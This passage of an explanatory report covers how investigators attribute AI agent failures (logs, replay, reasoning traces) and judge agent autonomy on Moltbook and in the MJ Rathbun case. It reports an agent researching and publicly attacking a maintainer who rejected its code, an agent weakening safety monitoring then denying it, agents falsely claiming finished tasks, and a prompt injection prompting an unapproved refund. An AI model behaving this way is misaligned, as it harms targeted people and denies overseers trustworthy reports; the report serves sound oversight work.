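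OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected with a simple search for the board's address. In a new sample of 100 messages, an AI analyst found the exact action behind 93. It linked another six to an agent without finding the action, and could not trace the last one. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. With a sample of this size, the true share could plausibly be between about 86% and 97%. The estimate doesn't cover messages agents exchanged elsewhere, though the researchers believe there were few.

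Some gaps remain even where the records are good. At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that something outside the agents ended the runs, but they don't know what. The report rightly leaves open whether a person shut them down, which would be an important instance of human steering.

The Medicare case still lacks a public estimate of this kind. OpenAI told Services Australia that its review had found "no evidence" that the model accessed patient records. The strength of that finding depends on how much of the agent's activity OpenAI had logged and how carefully anyone read the logs. The review covered billions of runs, so software must have done most of the searching. The email would have been more useful if it had included the number of actions in the agent's transcript, the share a person had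 read and any periods with missing records.

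## Finding which input or step produced the action: fault-finding, replay and the agent's own account

Even a complete log shows only the order of events, not which part of the context at step 8 led the model to propose the refund without approval. To find the cause, an investigator can search the log for the step that went wrong, rerun the agent with something changed, or ask the agent to explain itself.

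### Reading the log for the decisive step

Developers usually do this reading by hand, which is slow, so researchers have tried using language models instead. The standard test is Who&When, from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). It contains 184 failed attempts by 127 multi-agent systems to answer research questions. Most runs have at most ten steps, but 58 come from Magentic-One, a more elaborate system, and can exceed 100 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure. At first, each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

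The experts were looking for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if a run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let $\tau^{(t)}$ be the same run with the mistake at step $t$ corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. The decisive step is then

$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

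The experts inspected the logs and judged what a correction would have done, as *Artifact-to-Capability* (2026) points out. They didn't run the experiment that the definition describes.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it received a whole log at once. It found the right step most often when it went through the log one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Steps should be harder to identify than agents because a run has far more of them, but 14.2% is very low given that a random guess finds the right step in 19% of the short runs.

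Results have improved a lot since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has the best score on the full set. Its method traces how each step used earlier ones, and it finds the right agent in 72.3% of runs and the right step in 52.7%. Long runs are still much harder. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) reports finding the right step in 54.0% of the short runs and 31.0% of the long ones. *FALAT* (2026) reaches about 46% on the short runs and 29% on the long ones, and *ReCast* (2026) about 45% and 33%.

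Special methods for finding the faulty step may not be necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simply asked five recent commercial models to name it. The best scores were 52% on short runs and 39% on long ones, though the test included only 28 long runs. Claude Opus 5, one of the five, named the right agent in 82% of the long runs but the right step in only 36%. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran its method with five models and found no clear link between a model's general ability and its accuracy.

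The faulty step is hard to find partly because its consequences can look worse than the mistake itself. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover. The failed recovery attempts are easier to notice than the click, which looks ordinary.

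An agent can also misread a correct source, so tracing where information came from isn't enough. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a program correctly returns "Braintree and Honolulu", but the next agent reports "Honolulu and Quincy". Their method therefore checks whether each step used its source faithfully, which raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over tracing alone. In the wholesaler's run of 1 June, this check could flag step 14, where the agent dropped "on our side" from the supplier's sentence.

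A fault-finding tool also needs the text the model received. The Who&When logs contain only the agents' outputs, and Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that at least 21% of the failures can't be reliably attributed from those alone. On their own set of 220 failures, accuracy in identifying the faulty step was 30% with the full record and 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

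### What the scores measure

The step blamed for a failure can depend on which benchmark's definition is used. Suppose the wholesaler had a second agent that reviewed new notes every night, and it let the refund rule through. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is still the note. Chen and colleagues would assign the failure to the reviewer, because it was the last component that was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. Both answers are reasonable, so an investigator should report both steps.

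Some failures have no decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, used replay to check 596 failed customer-service runs for an action that had made success impossible, and found such an action in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have finished. The step labelled as the cause in such runs is the one where the agent gave up, which is usually the last. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the log, is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time in their data.

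High scores on a newer test, Who&When Pro, need similar caution. Its makers insert an error at a chosen step, so the correct answer is known. Deng and colleagues reach 80.3% on a selection of its text runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) shows that the inserted text can reveal where the error is. For the two agent systems that record reasoning, a simple classifier found the error in 95% to 100% of runs by reading each step's reasoning in isolation.

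The refund case is harder than these tests because it has two separate faults. Jiang and colleagues tried their method on 50 telecoms runs in which a user had complained and the problem could have several causes. Starting from the complaint, the method found at least one real cause in 47% of the runs. Only about 20% of the steps it named were real causes, so each one still needs to be checked.

The cause may also be in a saved file rather than in any step of the run. *TRACE* (2026) plants such faults. In one, a file of payment instructions gives a limit of $50,000 where the company's policy has $25,000, so the agent sends a $45,000 invoice on without a required review. Every step after the agent loads the file can be consistent with the file and still be wrong.

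### Replay with one input changed

Replay tests a suspected cause directly. The harness restores the context that the model received at step 8, removes the saved note and calls the model again. Restoring the context is easy if somebody kept a snapshot. One call proves little, because the model might have acted differently even with the note, so the investigator repeats the call several times with the note and several times without it.

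Suppose the agent proposes an unapproved refund in 18 of 20 runs with the note and in 1 of 20 without it. The estimated effect of the note is

$$\frac{18}{20} - \frac{1}{20} = 0.90 - 0.05 = 0.85$$

In this context, the note raised the chance of an unapproved refund by about 85 percentage points. That doesn't make the supplier 85% to blame, but it helps answer the legal "but for" question. If an unapproved refund happens 18 times in 20 with the note and once in 20 without it, then at most one of the 18 would have happened anyway.

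With only 20 runs of each kind, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.93, which is a wide range but far from zero throughout. A single run of each kind would be much weaker evidence. Even if the true refund rates were exactly 90% with the note and 5% without it, about one pair of runs in seven would fail to show a refund with the note and none without it.

Replay tests should include runs that keep the original action, as a baseline. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a simulated retailer whose agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock. They took 62 failed runs, restored each to the moment before a chosen step, and replaced the agent's action with a correction suggested by another model. They ran the agent five times from the corrected action and five times from the original action, then subtracted the second success rate from the first.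 Of the 13 models that suggested corrections, the best achieved a gain of 51.3 percentage points.

When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. Without this baseline, such successes would have been attributed to the diagnosis. The score in *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements rescues the run. If each rerun had a 28% chance of succeeding regardless of the replacement, at least one of five would succeed about 80% of the time, and the score would then count a harmless step as responsible.

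A correction can also work at a step other than the one where the fault began. If the harness had blocked the payment at step 9, the refund wouldn't have gone out, but the fault would still have begun with the bad rule from 1 June.

The investigator has to choose carefully which outcome to measure and what to change, and the wrong account needs its own test. If the agent proposes the account ending 4471 in 19 of 20 runs both with and without the note, the note had no visible effect on the choice of account, and the investigator should next change the returns form or the database result. The simplest change is a deletion. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results and replays from that step, so everything earlier stays identical. The investigator could also restore the words "on our side" to the note. If unapproved refunds then became rare, they were due more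 to the agent's shortening of the sentence than to the original sentence.

Replay can also locate the step at which the agent decided to act. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that issues a refund because a customer's message contained a hidden instruction. The agent decided on the refund one step before it called the refund tool. To find the deciding step, Shah reruns each step with nothing changed and measures how often the bad outcome disappears. Rerunning a step also means rerunning every later step, so an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which a rerun still clearly changes the outcome.

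### Causes that would each suffice

Changing one input at a time can miss a cause completely. Suppose the context of 12 June had also contained the agent's comment "no approval needed" from the sales system. The replays might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Saved note | Comment in the sales system | Unapproved refunds in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 18 |
| Removed | Present | 18 |
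| Present | Removed | 18 |
| Removed | Removed | 1 |

Removing only the note or only the comment has no effect, so an investigator who stopped there would wrongly clear both. The opposite error occurs when a failure needs two conditions together, such as the note and the lack of an enforced approval step. Removing either condition prevents the refund, so each looks fully responsible, and their separate effects add up to more than the total effect.

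Shah handles both cases with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. It removes the inputs in every possible order and averages the effect of removing each one. In the table, whichever input is removed first has an effect of 0 and the second has an effect of 0.85, so each averages 0.425. In Shah's tests on synthetic cases with known causes, the method gave 0.44 and 0.45 for two steps that had to fail together, close to the correct even split.

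An even split comes from the arithmetic and is not a judgment of fault. The number of runs also grows quickly as inputs are added. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, which would take 20,480 runs at 20 runs each, so Shah randomly samples orders instead.

### Why identical inputs give different outputs

A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most probable token, the same context often produces different answers on a shared server.

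The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With four significant digits, 1000 + 0.4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 0.4 leaves it there. But if the computer adds 0.4 + 0.4 first, the total of 1000.8 rounds to 1001. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards can differ.

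Thinking Machines, an AI company, measured the effect in 2025. According to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to the open model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero produced 80 different answers, which first diverged at around the 103rd token. When the company rewrote the calculations to run in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. A customer can't apply this fix to somebody else's server. Shah notes that some of the newest models don't accept a temperature setting, but that a local model handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed replays exactly.

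The wholesaler should therefore first check how often an unchanged replay reproduces the recorded action. Shah reports this rate alongside the results. Two methods can reduce the noise. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) keeps the random numbers behind the original output and reuses them with the edited prompt, so that chance affects both versions equally. *Artifact-to-Capability* describes a method that avoids repeated runs by measuring how probable the recorded action becomes when parts of the context are added or removed. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which a customer of a hosted service may not have.

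If the model always gave the same answer to the same input, 20 identical replays would provide no more information than one. The investigator would have to vary irrelevant details, such as the order of the day's returns, to learn whether the note's effect was robust or depended on the exact text of the input.

### Changed services and retired models

Replay is dangerous if the tools are live. The 40 runs in the example would send 19 more refunds, totaling $9,120. The runs would also not be faithful to the original, because the refund service would by then report that it had already refunded return 2093.

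Canale and Soulis avoid this because their retailer is simulated. Before each test, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that every response matches the original byte for byte. Shah's demonstrations also use stand-in tools and leave real ones out of scope. For the refund, the wholesaler can stop each replay as soon as the model proposes an action, before the harness carries it out. That is enough to test how the note affects that proposal.

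Longer replays need substitutes for the outside services, and recorded responses don't cover anything new the agent does. Without the note, for example, the agent might ask Alice for approval. Somebody then has to decide what the simulated Alice replies, and the rest of the run depends on that choice. A working environment does seem to help a little. When Chen and colleagues let a fault-finding agent rerun the system to check its suspicions, step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%.

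A retired model is harder to replace. If the provider withdraws the version that ran on 12 June, the wholesaler can replay the context on its successor, but this only shows how the successor treats the note. Two models can behave very differently. Canale and Soulis found 21 stable failures when one small model attempted 20 late-delivery tasks. A second small model had none on 70 tasks that included those 20. An operator who uses an open model can keep a copy of it. Other operators can replay the original model only while the provider still offers it, so it is safer for them to run the replays soon after an incident.

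### Asking the agent and reading its reasoning

Asking the agent why it sent the money takes little effort, but the model has no memory of 03:12, so the harness has to give it the log first. The model then explains the refund from the log as any other reader would, even if it writes "I assumed that approval wasn't needed". If the provider has updated the model since the refund, the explanation comes from a different model than the one that sent the money.

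An agent's reports during a run are also unreliable. In one of the failed runs that Canale and Soulis describe, the agent claimed in its closing summary that it had handled a ticket, although the required email to the customer was missing or incomplete. In October 2026 OpenAI described a case in which an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied having done so.

Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence, because it was in the context when the model chose its action. It can also show what the model had noticed. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. But the reasoning may leave out what mattered most. Suppose that at step 8 the model wrote, "This is under $500, so I can go ahead." That suggests the note influenced the action, and the investigator can test this by removing the note. If unapproved refunds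 still occur in 18 of 20 runs, the note wasn't needed, even though the model's reasoning pointed to it. If the reasoning never mentions the note but removing it cuts unapproved refunds to 1 in 20 runs, the reasoning omitted the main cause.

Such omissions may become more common. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. Empty or bland reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't take something into account.

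Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they read a log, to find the faulty step in that log. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the classifier was right in 47.6% of the short Who&When runs, while the model's own answers were right in 14.3% at best. The model's internal activity apparently contained useful information that didn't reach its answer. But the classifiers learned from labelled examples, so they may rely on patterns that the model doesn't use. The experiment also concerned faults in other agents' logs, so it is only indirect evidence about how well a model explains its own actions.

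Investigators often can't read the full reasoning. In the tests by Canale and Soulis, the models averaged between about 1,100 and 41,700 hidden reasoning tokens per diagnosis. Some providers give customers only a short summary of this text. If the note is missing from the summary of step 8, the investigator can't tell whether it was also missing from the full reasoning. The harness should label the text as a summary so nobody later quotes it as the model's own words. Replay is still possible, because it needs only the context and the action that followed.

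## Judging autonomy from public traces: Moltbook and the MJ Rathbun case

Replaying an agent's run requires the context the model received, which usually only the operator or the model provider has. Outsiders have only the agent's public traces, such as its posts and their timestamps, and whatever the operator later chooses to reveal. In two well-known cases in early 2026, people tried to judge from such traces whether agents had acted on their own. One was a social network full of AI agents, and the other was an attack that an agent published on a programmer who had rejected its code.

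### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network on which Wilson and colleagues later tested their thirteen agents, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion and declaring hostility towards humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

It was unclear how much of this the agents had come up with themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Wiz found the site's database open to anyone, and whoever accessed it could post as any agent. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million registered agents, or roughly 88 each. According to *When Agents Talk*, people could also get past the test meant to keep humans out, and post through the site's programming interface. That study found two spam campaigns, which peaked at about 5,000 posts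 in one minute. A post under an agent's name could therefore come from an agent on a timer, from an agent whose owner had just told it what to write, or from a person using the agent's account.

Li tried to tell these apart by timing. Moltbook's agents mostly ran on OpenClaw, and the site's instructions set a minimum of four hours between heartbeat visits. An agent that posts when its timer wakes it should post at fairly even intervals, whereas people prompt their agents whenever they feel like it. Li measured the evenness with the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean $\mu$:

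$$\text{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Suppose one agent posts at intervals of 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0 hours, and another at intervals of 0.2, 13, 0.5 and 2.3 hours. Both average 4.0 hours. The standard deviation is about 0.07 hours for the first agent and 5.3 hours for the second, so their CoVs are about 0.02 and 1.3. (A common variant of the standard deviation, which divides by one less than the number of intervals, would give 1.5 for the second agent. With so few posts, the choice of formula can move an agent across a threshold.)

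The data covered fourteen days and included 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents. Li used only post times, because agents often comment in response to others. Only 9,838 agents had the minimum of five posts needed for a score.

| CoV | Li's reading | Agents | Share of the 9,838 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
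| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is a share of the agents Li's method could classify, which excludes the 46,094 that posted fewer than five times. The 5,387 agents in that group were 9.6% of all the agents on Moltbook. The majority also depends on Li's choice of threshold. The median CoV was 1.08, so raising the threshold from 1.0 to 1.1 would have turned the majority into a minority.

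### Where six viral themes came from

Li also looked for the origins of six themes that had made headlines. For each theme, Li searched for the earliest post or comment that contained certain keywords, looked up its author's CoV, and compared how common the theme was before and after a shutdown of the site in early February. Li judged that people had probably started a theme if the author's CoV was above 1.0 or if the theme's share of posts more than halved after the shutdown, unless the theme matched a topic that Moltbook suggested to agents.

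Li attributed four of the themes to people. The accounts that first posted about consciousness, cryptocurrency promotion and "Crustafarianism" (the agents' religion, based on crustaceans) all posted irregularly. The account that first posted an anti-human manifesto had a CoV of 0.88, which is ambiguous, but such posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards. A fifth theme, in which agents wrote about "my human", also saw its share of posts fall by more than half, but Li traced it to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions. The evidence on the sixth, secret languages, was mixed. Li concludes that no viral theme started with a clearly autonomous agent.

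This conclusion sounds stronger than it is. Li could classify only four of the six first authors by their timing. Since 84.7% of all classifiable agents had a CoV of 0.5 or more, four agents picked at random would have the same result about half the time:

$$0.847^4 \approx 0.51$$

A fall in a theme's share of posts doesn't distinguish human prompting from other causes either. Li attributes the phrase "my human" to the platform, yet its share fell from 17.2% to 4.4%, a steeper drop than for consciousness. The first agent to use a word also may not have influenced its later popularity. The keywords for consciousness included "awareness" and "existence", so an early post on another subject could easily have been counted as the theme's origin.

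By contrast, *Agents in the Wild*, a study of 27,269 agents on the same site over nine days, reports that agents "spontaneously" developed governance, economies and organised religion. A religion's founding post would look the same whether or not the agent's owner had asked for it, so the posts alone can't show which study is right about the religion.

### The shutdown as a test of the method

Measuring how often the timing labels are wrong would require a set of agents whose owners had recorded when they prompted them. Li had no such set and looked for indirect support. If irregular posting is a sign of human involvement, irregular agents might post more advertising or belong more often to throwaway accounts. Li found no statistically significant association between irregular posting and either content or ownership. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association),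 was 0.04 for both.

Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture different aspects of human involvement. They may, since an owner can schedule advertising at regular hours, but the result would look the same if the timing labels were mostly noise. The shutdown is therefore the main evidence for the method, as Li acknowledges.

Moltbook went offline after the security breach (for 44 hours, according to Li) and cancelled every agent's login credentials. This should have affected closely supervised agents differently from unsupervised ones, but Li's paper gives two conflicting accounts of which agents returned first.

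In one account, the irregular agents returned first because attentive owners logged them back in at once, while unattended agents stayed logged out until somebody noticed the outage. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. In the other account, the regular agents returned first because they "required no manual reconfiguration". Their share rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February.

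The two sets of numbers could both be right, because they cover different periods. But the two explanations contradict each other on whether unattended agents needed their owners to log them in again. The shutdown is a poor test of the method if a quick return by either group would have counted as support for it.

The figures have other problems too:

- The 36.9% is hard to square with the 54.8% of agents that Li classes as irregular elsewhere. Against 54.8%, the difference in the first six hours shrinks from 51 percentage points to 33.
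- The start and end that Li gives, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. A length of 44 hours would fit a start on 1 February, a date that also appears in the paper.
- The site may not have been fully offline for either period. Li's own data includes 101 comments from four busy accounts on 2 February. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, a study that uses another copy of the site's data, quotes posts from 1 and 2 February.

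A long gap can also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, except for one 44-hour break among its 20 intervals, has a mean interval of 6 hours and a standard deviation of about 8.7 hours, which gives a CoV of 1.45. Li would class this agent as human-influenced, although it missed heartbeats only while the site was down. Li describes removing intervals of less than a second, but not the gap that the shutdown caused. Any agent that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would have such a gap. This may partly explain why so many of the agents that returned in the first six hours looked irregular.

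Li finished the paper in under three weeks with heavy use of AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The timing measurements are still useful, but nobody has shown how well they distinguish prompted agents from unprompted ones.

### Irregular timing without a human

Lewis, a philosopher, raised a more general objection in August 2026. An agent that nobody is prompting can post irregularly for many reasons. Another agent may mention it and trigger an immediate reply. The site may limit how often it can post, so the harness has to try again later. Its owner's laptop may shut down, or the owner may run out of credit with the model provider. The agent may also start on schedule and decide not to post. Lewis concludes that regular posting can settle whether an agent is acting without prompting, but irregular posting is only evidence that someone is prompting it.

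The last of these causes is easy to put into numbers. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability $p$ each time, independently of what it did before. The CoV of its posting intervals is then

$$\text{CoV} = \sqrt{1-p}$$

An agent that posts on three out of four heartbeats has a CoV of 0.5. If it posts less often, it falls outside Li's autonomous group, even though no person has intervened. The CoV is 0.71 for an agent that posts on half of its heartbeats and 0.95 for one that posts on a tenth of them. Skipped heartbeats alone can't raise the CoV above 1.0, but a single long outage can, as with the 44-hour gap.

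Lewis relies instead on bursts of comments that are too fast for a person. The agent eudaemon_0 once posted two comments, of 704 and 763 characters, less than a thousandth of a second apart. Another agent, void_watcher, answered three comments within about 1.1 seconds. Each reply addressed the specific comment it answered, and those comments were only about three minutes old, so nobody could have prepared the replies long in advance.

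This is strong evidence that software wrote and sent the replies. Such signatures don't rule out human puppeteering, although Lewis argues that they do. An owner could have told void_watcher to answer its comments, and the harness would have sent the replies just as quickly. Of void_watcher's 34 recorded posts and comments, 32 fell within about eight hours. That could be one long automated session, or an owner could have spent an evening giving the agent things to write about.

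Very even posting around the clock is good evidence that a timer started the posts, and very fast bursts are good evidence that a program sent them. Irregular posting is weak evidence of a person. None of these patterns shows who chose the subject. For example, in Li's data, four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments collected up to 5 February. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Li attributes this timing to a script with a human campaign behind it.

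If an owner tells an agent to praise a cryptocurrency every four hours, the agent will also have a very low CoV. Li's method would class it as autonomous, even though it would be doing exactly what its owner told it to do.

### The rejected code and the hostile post

The MJ Rathbun dispute was over one post by one agent. MJ Rathbun ran on OpenClaw, looked for bugs in scientific software and proposed fixes through an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share and discuss code. On 10 February 2026 it proposed a small change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, a saved copy of the proposal, shows that the change would have replaced one function with a faster equivalent where the agent considered this safe. The agent cited running-time savings of 24% and 36%, taken from measurements in matplotlib's own description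 of the problem.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, closed the proposal. Because low-quality AI contributions had been taking up too much of the maintainers' time, matplotlib required that a human be able to show they understood any new code. Shambaugh tells the story in four posts on his blog, The Shamblog, beginning with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Shambaugh gives a second reason in his next post, which also appears as AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). He had set this task aside for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have needed to make the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the speedup was too fragile and varied too much between machines to be worthwhile, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from anyone.

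The agent researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of "gatekeeping". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent then linked to the post in the matplotlib discussion, in a message that ended "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (Willison, 2026, *12th February 2026*). The agent later published an apology, but the hostile post stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

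News coverage soon added false evidence. Ars Technica published an article with invented quotations from Shambaugh, the main witness. It later retracted the article and admitted that AI had generated the quotations.

At this point nobody knew who ran the agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that an owner could just as easily have prompted it to do so.

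### Fifty-nine hours of activity

Shambaugh asked his readers for help analysing the agent's activity on GitHub, where every comment and code change has a public timestamp. One of them, Robert Lehmann, showed him how to collect the data. The Shamblog's third post on the case reports that MJ Rathbun had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The hostile post appeared eight hours into this period.

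Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. It is hard to explain as one person's typing, since that person would have had to go two and a half days without sleep. It is also more robust evidence than a CoV, because it depends on the absence of any long break and not on how even the intervals were. But the agent could have shown the same pattern of activity if someone had given it an order in the eighth hour.

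Some invented probabilities illustrate the difference. Suppose an investigator starts with a 60% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 30% chance that its operator ordered the attack and a 10% chance that a person was posing as an agent. If a person would be only a tenth as likely as an agent to produce such a block of activity, the probabilities become about 66%, 33% and 1%. The timing nearly rules out a human impostor, but an undirected attack is still twice as likely as a directed one.

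Shambaugh also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which might have revealed when its operator was awake. But the agent was often responding to other people, so he thought the plot probably reflected when American users were online.

He also asked whoever ran the agent to come forward, anonymously if they wished, with the history of its personality file, SOUL.md. To guard against impostors, he asked the operator to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts.

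### The operator's account

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the hostile post. The Shamblog's fourth post on the case reproduces their statement. They had set up MJ Rathbun as a kind of "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several providers so that no single company would see all of its work.

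By this account, the operator gave the agent a broad job and little supervision. They told it to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes, and to set up its own scheduled tasks. They also told it to blog frequently so that they could read about its work without getting messages. Their own messages were usually short, such as "what code did you fix?" or "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on its code, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". They denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it went up. After the agent told them about the negative reaction, they wrote only that it should "act more professional".

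The operator denied ordering the attack and denied reviewing the post, but between those two denials wrote, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". They presumably left out the word "not", since the rest of the statement makes little sense otherwise. But whether they told the agent what to say is the point in dispute, and there is no message log to check the statement against.

The apology was also conditional. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes it as "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator did not explain why they left the agent running for six days after the attack.

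They also published the agent's SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default file opened by telling the agent that it was "becoming someone", but this version read, "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" It encouraged the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when right. The "only real rule" was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game".

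Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so ordinary. It contains no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. A file like this could plausibly make an agent more combative, as an argumentative SOUL.md did in the later experiment by Wilson and colleagues. But researching a critic and publishing an attack on him goes well beyond being argumentative, and nobody has tested whether this file would lead a model to do that.

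If the operator's account is true, they set the goal and the agent chose the attack. Nobody approved the post, but the operator had already told the agent to stop asking, and they could have shut it down on any of the next six days. It would then be fair to say that the agent acted autonomously in producing the post, but that description leaves out the operator's instructions and their failure to intervene.

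### Shambaugh's explanations and odds

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an AI.

He cites the 59-hour block and the speed of the work as evidence that the agent operated autonomously. The agent produced long posts one after another, with research and some obvious factual errors, faster than a person could have by hand. The posts read like AI writing, but the operator's statement has spelling mistakes and a distinct voice. The statement also has curly apostrophes, which suggests a word processor, while the agent's are straight.

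This is good evidence that a model wrote the hostile post, but it is equally consistent with an operator who asked for one. Only a few of Shambaugh's points bear on whether the operator gave an order:

- The operator denied it, and eventually came forward without having to.
- The agent wrote in a GitHub comment that it had received corrective guidance only after the incident.
- The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which doesn't fit an operator who wanted to cause trouble.
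- There was little reason beforehand to expect that the post would attract much attention.

The first point comes from someone with an interest in playing down their role. The second comes from the agent, whose comment Shambaugh considered confused because the agent also claimed to have deployed itself. The other two points are sensible but indirect. Shambaugh's reasons for favoring autonomy over human direction therefore rest more on testimony and plausibility than on the forensic evidence.

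The 75% covers two possible histories. In one, the operator wrote the personality file more or less as published, and the attack was a predictable result of carelessness. The misspelt lines sound as if a person wrote them, and the file includes an instruction for the agent to tell its user about any changes. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself, as OpenClaw's default text encouraged it to. Many lines read like AI writing, and the agent had spent time on Moltbook, where it could have picked up ideas. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added. Shambaugh thinks the truth is probably in between, with a few lines from the operator and some edits by the agent.

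How much of the 75% counts as autonomy depends on whether the personality file is treated as human instruction. In his second post, Shambaugh had grouped an order to write the agent's post with a SOUL.md that told the agent to retaliate, and contrasted both with behaviour that emerged on its own. A file that tells an agent to "push back when necessary" comes close to the first group. Someone who used this earlier division could accept the same facts and give a noticeably lower figure for autonomy.

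The case that the operator directed the attack rests mostly on possibilities nobody can check. The operator is anonymous and could have invented both the statement and the SOUL.md. They could also have sent the agent a message at any time during the 59 hours. They may have wanted attention, since OpenClaw was fashionable at the time, and they waited six days to speak. Within an hour or two of the story going viral, someone created a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which would have given its creator a reason to stir up interest. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably created it. A commenter on his post argued more specifically that the attack differed too much in tone from the agent's other blog posts to have come from the agent alone.

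Shambaugh offers two pieces of evidence for the third explanation, that a person posed as an agent. One is that no such attack had happened before. The other is Li's study, which he cites as an estimate that 54% of Moltbook activity came from "humans masquerading as bots". This overstates Li's finding, which concerns agents rather than activity. Among agents with at least five posts, 54.8% had irregular timing, which Li interprets as a sign of human influence. That influence could be an owner prompting a real agent, which is Shambaugh's second explanation. Shambaugh acknowledges that it is unclear whether the figure reflects prompting or something more manual. The study offers little support for the idea that no agent was involved, and MJ Rathbun's regular hours are evidence against that idea.

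Shambaugh argues that the exact degree of autonomy matters little to anyone but safety researchers. Either people can now order personalised attacks with little effort, or agents can launch them unprompted, and the target suffers equally. This is right about the harm, but the two explanations call for different precautions. Preventing an agent from editing its own personality file would help if those edits led to the attack, but not if an operator ordered it.

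### The records that would decide

The log of messages between the operator and the agent would settle whether the operator directed the attack. The most important messages are those sent between the closing of the proposal and the publication of the hostile post. A message such as "write a post about him" would show that the operator directed the attack. If the operator had sent only "respond how you want", or nothing at all, it would be far more likely that the agent decided to attack on its own. But the log would have to go back to the start of the experiment, because the operator could have told the agent weeks earlier to hit back at anyone who rejected its code.

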